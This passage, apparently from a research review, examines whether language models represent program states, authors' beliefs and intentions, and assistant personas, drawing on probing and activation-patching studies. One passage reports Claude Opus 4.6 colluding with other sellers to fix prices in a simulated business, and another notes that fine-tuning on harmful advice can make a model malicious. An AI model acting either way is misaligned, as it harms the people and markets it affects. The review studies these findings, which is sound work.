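acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M),

but measuring it means training a second language model on text from M′. They prove that a cheaper measurement, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), can't exceed this contribution if acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). They also require acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), so that the alternative world is no harder to learn and probe than the real one. If both conditions hold, any positive result means that some of the probe's accuracy comes from the model.

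For M′, they rotated the meanings of move, turnLeft and turnRight and left the marker commands unchanged. They used random programs of 1 to 15 commands and put the starting grid where the final grid would be, so the text no longer revealed the result. The differences were still positive. For states after 6 to 10 commands, the differences were about 12 points with the one-layer probe and 15 with the two-layer probe. For earlier and later states, they were about 4 and 7.

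Swapping move with turnLeft gave nearly the same results. This is reassuring because exchanging two commands makes the two worlds exact counterparts, so both conditions follow from symmetry. Swapping left with right gave only noise around zero, which the researchers attributed to the mirrored traces being too similar to the originals. This null result doesn't support the syntactic record hypothesis, since a probe that reads true states could also produce it. The move-and-turn results are the best evidence in this work that the model does some of the execution itself.

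The model might also have recalled states from its training data. A program's state after six commands could have appeared there as the final grid of a six-command program, but no training program was short enough to show the state after five or fewer. In their 2024 conference paper, Jin and Rinard tested for recall by including programs of 1 to 5 commands. The two-layer probe still gave the right direction about 87% to 89% of the time on states after one to five commands. The linear probe's accuracy on direction, however, jumped from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, which is a sign of some recall. In a stricter test in their follow-up, Jin and Rinard trained probes only on states after 6 to 10 commands and tested them on the rest. The difference from the altered world remained positive, so recall can't account for the whole result.

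### States the robot has not reached yet

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two commands further ahead, and took the probes' success as a sign that the model represents what it is going to write. But most commands leave the robot where it is, so a probe can score well with little information about future commands. In the 2024 results, most of these probes did worse than giving the current state as the answer. Only the two-layer probe predicting two commands ahead did better, scoring 77.3% against 75.6%.

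The 2023 version appears to offer stronger evidence about future states. The best possible guess from the true current direction was right 62.2% of the time one step ahead and 40.7% two steps ahead, while the probe was right 68.4% and 61.0% of the time. However, the probe's figures count only cases in which a probe had already identified the current direction correctly, and those may have been easier. The text given to the model also includes where the robot must finish, which limits what the robot can do next. The model probably contains some information about future states, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the current state.

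### Are the grids already a source of meaning?

Unit tests specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller's exception for them applied only if the developer equipped the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. The five pairs of grids work much like unit tests, but Jin and Rinard reply that their model was not specially equipped to interpret them and learned from them through ordinary next-symbol prediction.

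This answers the point about equipment well, but it doesn't meet Bender and Koller's Java challenge, which rules out sample inputs and outputs. The Karel texts contain both commands and examples of what the commands do, although the examples are also strings of symbols. The experiment shows that a model can work out the effects of individual commands from examples of whole programs, which is narrower than the 2023 paper's conclusion that "meaning is learnable from form".

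Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, had asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such examples. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, such as whether 2+2 equals 4. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, stop at the first one equal to a given expression, and use that string's position as the expression's meaning. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

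This can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that check whether a number n is less than a secret number M, where n varies from program to program and M may be infinite. If the answer has been "true" for every n the learner has tried, M could be infinite or just above the largest n tried. No finite number of questions can distinguish these two cases, so the learner must get some program wrong.

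Jin and Rinard present their result as a contrast to this argument, but the two are compatible. The proof requires a learner to make no mistakes on an unlimited range of programs, while the Karel model works on a small grid and still makes mistakes. Their version of Karel has no variables, and a command always changes a given state in the same way, so it is closer to the languages that Merrill and colleagues proved learnable. They also note that the learner could find M quickly if n were limited.

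### Does the model use what the probes find?

Unlike the beaker splice, the Karel experiments don't edit the model's hidden states to see whether the model then writes a different program. The model might therefore compute the robot's position without using it to choose the next command.

In August 2024, MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* described "simulations of reality developing deep within LLMs" and a model that was starting to understand its instructions. Rinard gives a more accurate account later in the article, saying that it is an open question whether the LLM uses its internal model to solve the task and that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question". Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University who wasn't involved, called the design elegant and the findings optimistic, "suggesting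 that maybe LLMs can learn something deeper" about what language means.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, ran the missing kind of test on a different task. They trained a small model from scratch on programs made of 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, followed by a question about one variable. The model learned to answer more than 99.9% of the questions correctly. They then changed the starting number in a copy of a program, ran the model on both versions, and copied hidden states from the altered run into the original one. In certain places, this switched the model's answer to the new number, and they could trace the number as the model passed it from one assignment to the next.

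Yet linear probes recovered the values of all the variables at most 8.9% of the time. The model seems to follow only the chain of assignments it needs, without keeping a complete record of the state in one place where a linear probe can read it. This resembles what Tang and colleagues found in the boxes task, except that here the model was almost always right. A model can therefore run a program reliably without storing the whole trace in the form that Jin and Rinard's method can detect.

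A probe can also find a fact in a model's hidden states before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 16 pretrained models short Python programs whose answers were single digits. They trained a linear probe at each layer to find the answer. They also inserted each layer's hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then ran the model's remaining layers to produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both methods succeeded, the probe found the answer 10.7 layers earlier on average, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

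Researchers have since probed models that write ordinary software. *CodeRL+* (2025) uses probes to compare how well differently trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model represent the final values of variables in code they wrote. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two models as they worked through 1,231 real programming tasks, reading files, editing code and running tests. A linear probe predicted whether the current code would pass the benchmark's tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen passing version above a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing would give 0.5.

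Their probes also predicted, better than chance, whether the code would pass about 25 steps later. This result has the same weakness as the look-ahead results in Karel. The median run had only two edits, so the code often stays the same for many steps, and predicting no change is a harder baseline to beat than chance. The main control, shuffling the labels, can't rule out that the probes pick up on the task's difficulty or on test results the agent has just read. Silva and colleagues say their probes don't show that the agents use this information, and they leave editing the hidden states to future work.

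## Modelling the authors of text: Andreas (2022)

A text gives evidence about the situation it describes, and also about what its author knows, wants and intends. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of people mentioned in it. He also argued that these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say.

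In one example, Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat, a physicist, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Andreas changed the story so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that Pat is wrong.

On Andreas's account, beliefs exist only for the particular author or character that a language model is representing at the time. He did not claim that the model as a whole is an agent. Its training text comes from people who contradict each other, so he saw no reason to expect the whole model to hold a belief about anything. He held that models have beliefs and goals at most in the way that a robot's planning software does, and he denied that they are human-like in any general sense.

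### Where text comes from

Andreas borrowed his picture of an agent from the belief-desire-intention account, which he credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has a belief B about the state of the world, for example a probability for each state it might be in, and desires D, which rank possible future states. Together these lead to an intention I to act in a certain way. Some intentions are communicative, meaning that the agent plans to tell others something that will get them to help bring about what the agent wants. The resulting text is the utterance U. In symbols,

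(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I).

The first line draws an agent from a population, the second gives that agent an intention, and the third turns the intention into words. A model's training data contain only the words. Andreas acknowledges that this is a simplification, since people write some text without a particular aim and computer programs generate some of it.

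If authors differ, then the next words depend on who is writing. For a text so far c and possible authors a, the rules of probability give

p(next | c) = Σₐ p(next | a, c) p(a | c).

The last term is a guess about the author, and a better guess improves the model's predictions. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it, a model needs some idea of what else a person with this odd belief would believe, and general knowledge of rutabagas is little help.

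People usually have their beliefs before they start writing, but a model starts generating text without a fixed set of beliefs. Each word it samples narrows down who could have written the text so far, and later words then have to fit that author.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believe one set of statements, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists statements that its author believes.

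Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An article that opens with five A statements is almost certainly by an A-type author, because an O-type author would open that way only one time in 32. The chance that the next statement comes from the B set is therefore about 1.5%. A model that used only each statement's overall frequency in the encyclopedia would put the chance at 50%.

Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state after each. Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth symbol identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each statement is one symbol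 and the sets don't overlap, 98% is about the best possible score, because O-type authors sometimes pick all five statements from one set. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

The experiment provides clean evidence for both claims, but only for very simple authors. They have no desires or intentions, and their beliefs consist only of which of three lists they copy from. The experiment still shows that a model trained on contradictory data can write consistently within one document.

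### Three case studies

For evidence from real text, Andreas turned to earlier experiments, all on models that are now old. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single number in its hidden state predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that number at one extreme or the other made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas counts this as representing an intention, the reviewer's aim of expressing an attitude. The edit is good evidence that the number affects the output, but it is less clear that the number represents an intention, because a network that tracked only the tone of the words so far would behave the same way.

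Andreas's evidence for beliefs is the 2021 work on beakers and text adventures. The beaker texts describe only one possible situation, and nobody in them is wrong about it, so a probe that detects an empty beaker could be detecting either the fact that it is empty or somebody's belief that it is. The text adventures come closer to showing beliefs, because the probe also separated what a player couldn't yet know from what was false. Andreas also overstates the splice result when he writes that models "never" poured from a beaker edited to be empty, since about a quarter of T5's instructions still used an emptied one.

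For desires, he used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and described a wish to be truthful raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The prompts didn't contain the answers, so the model must already have had information that it used only when the text seemed to come from a truthful author. The result shows that describing an author changes what the model writes, but since nobody looked inside the model, it's unclear whether any hidden state represents that author's desire.

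### Inferring an intention and having one

One objection is that a system can infer what an author is trying to do without trying to do it itself. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could model B's friendliness accurately without wanting to help A fend off the bear.

Andreas largely accepts this. He claims that the inferred state is related to the text in the same way as an author's intention, not that the model wants anything. This is still a reply to Bender and Koller's argument from form, because if he is right, a model can recover part of an author's intention from the author's words. He then suggests a practical use, in which a separate system with real goals translates them into the model's internal representation of intentions and the model generates the text. He regards text-only training as a head start in building such a system, which would still need to learn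 by interacting with the world.

A later finding strengthens the comparison with intentions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the line, and then influenced the words leading up to it. Jin and Rinard had looked for something similar in their robot programs, with weaker results. Like an intention, a plan for a rhyme forms before the act and guides it, but it is far from a reason for writing the poem.

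### The limits Andreas named

Andreas gave several reasons why models of the time often failed to stay coherent. Training data rarely record what the author believed or wanted, so a model has to discover these variables unaided and may settle on the wrong ones. A context window of a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) can't hold everything a person believes. A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but planning can require a search of any length.

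Context windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, though a long context is not the lasting memory that Andreas also listed as missing. Models now routinely write out intermediate reasoning, which gives them more computation. He had worried that such notes would use up the context, but longer windows have made this less of a problem. Developers also train models to act over many steps. In one simulation described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit and colluded with other sellers to fix prices. Training data remains a problem because almost no text is labelled with its author's state of mind.

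All of Andreas's evidence was in English, and he expected these inferences to be worse in languages with less training text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives some support for this. It compares the internal direction that marks a model's assistant character in English with the equivalent direction in other languages. The similarity is 0.918 for the group of languages with the most resources and 0.713 for the group with the fewest, where 1 means the same direction.

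### Tracking what a character believes

The beaker experiments couldn't separate a belief from a fact. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which the two differ. Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

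The researchers found that Llama-3-70B labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word for each drink, the model stores the labels of the matching character and container. When asked about Carla and her container, it uses their labels to find the drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name.

They tested this by copying the hidden state at the last token from a second story into the original. The answer to the original was "coffee". In the second story, the order was reversed and the drinks were different, so the answer was "tea". Copying from layer 56 onwards, out of 80, changed the original answer to "tea", as expected. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the hidden state contained only something like "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story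 was beer. One would not expect this result if the model just associated names with drinks.

When the text adds that one character can see the other, the model also looks up what the observed character did. If researchers copy the hidden states behind that lookup from a story where Carla can see Bob into one where she can't, the model's answer changes from "unknown" to the name of Bob's drink.

This is much better evidence than Andreas had in 2022 that models represent what people in a text know, and that the representation determines the output, but it is narrow. Each experiment used 80 two-character stories, and the model had answered the questions about all of them correctly. Characters in stories of this kind may lack knowledge, but they never hold false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to a second, more varied set of stories. The model also seems to store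 the pieces of Carla's beliefs and put them together when asked a question, rather than keep a finished list. Tang and colleagues found something similar with boxes.

### The persona a model adopts

Other researchers have studied the character a model itself writes as, now usually called its persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles and averaged the hidden states for each. The roles differed mainly along one direction, with the models' usual helpful assistant near one end and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. Pushing the hidden states away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim a human name and life story. Limiting how far the hidden states could move from the assistant end cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

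The same direction already affected models that had only been pretrained. Pushing these models towards the assistant end made them continue "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant. This fits Andreas's account well, since it suggests that the assistant grew out of kinds of author the model had learned from ordinary text.

The evidence on desires has also improved, and now includes the kind of internal test that the TruthfulQA result lacked. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a linear probe to predict which tasks they preferred. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the probe's direction to the first task's hidden states and subtracting it from the second's raised the chance of choosing the first task to about 99%, while reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. Random directions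 had no effect.

Gilg and colleagues then gave the model an "evil" persona, whose preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15). The probe, trained only on the assistant, still predicted the evil persona's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak but positive, which suggests that the model partly reuses one representation for what the current persona wants. They found no clear sign of a further set of preferences that stays the same across personas.

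Beliefs appear to work differently. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. They used a probe for truth, scaled so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. The largest shift, 0.28, came from fine-tuning on harmful advice, which can make a model malicious in general. This shift was greatest for false claims about historical atrocities.

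In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3 in which an AI comes to claim that it is conscious or divine. By the end, the results of a probe for factual answers had reversed on questions about that topic. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the results switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. The results for general science questions changed little, so this finding does not contradict the earlier one. A role can change what the model represents as true about the subject of the conversation while leaving most of its general knowledge alone. In both cases, the probe may also be measuring how likely a statement is to appear, rather than whether the model treats it as true.

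### Does one assistant give the whole model beliefs?

Andreas argued that a whole model has no beliefs of its own because its training text comes from many authors who disagree. This no longer describes all of a model's training, because after pretraining, developers train it on dialogues in which one side is always the same helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who cite Andreas as a forerunner, describe this as selecting and refining one character from the many that pretraining produced. They think it makes sense to talk about that character's beliefs and goals, but are more wary of attributing any to the underlying model.

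Some of their evidence suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to ask for a simple probability calculation (heads) or a program to help poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

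Other evidence suggests that models still represent many authors. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a data file and continued the file. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the assistant persona in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, even when nobody is trying to make them. Beckmann and Butlin therefore doubt that the whole model is the right place to look for a mind, and consider a single conversation or a stable persona more promising. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also defends treating the characters as if they had beliefs and desires.

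Assistant training weakens Andreas's claim as a description of the models people now use, which by default express a fairly stable set of views and preferences. But it doesn't show that those views belong to the whole model, since a different prompt can still bring out a character with other preferences. A bigger problem for his position is that Llama still represented the aether as false while playing Darwin, when on his account it should have represented only Darwin's beliefs. Those judgements might belong to the assistant, which could still be present during the role-play, or to something the model shares across all its characters. Sturgeon and colleagues' main experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they used models that had already had assistant training. Repeating them on models that have only been pretrained would help.
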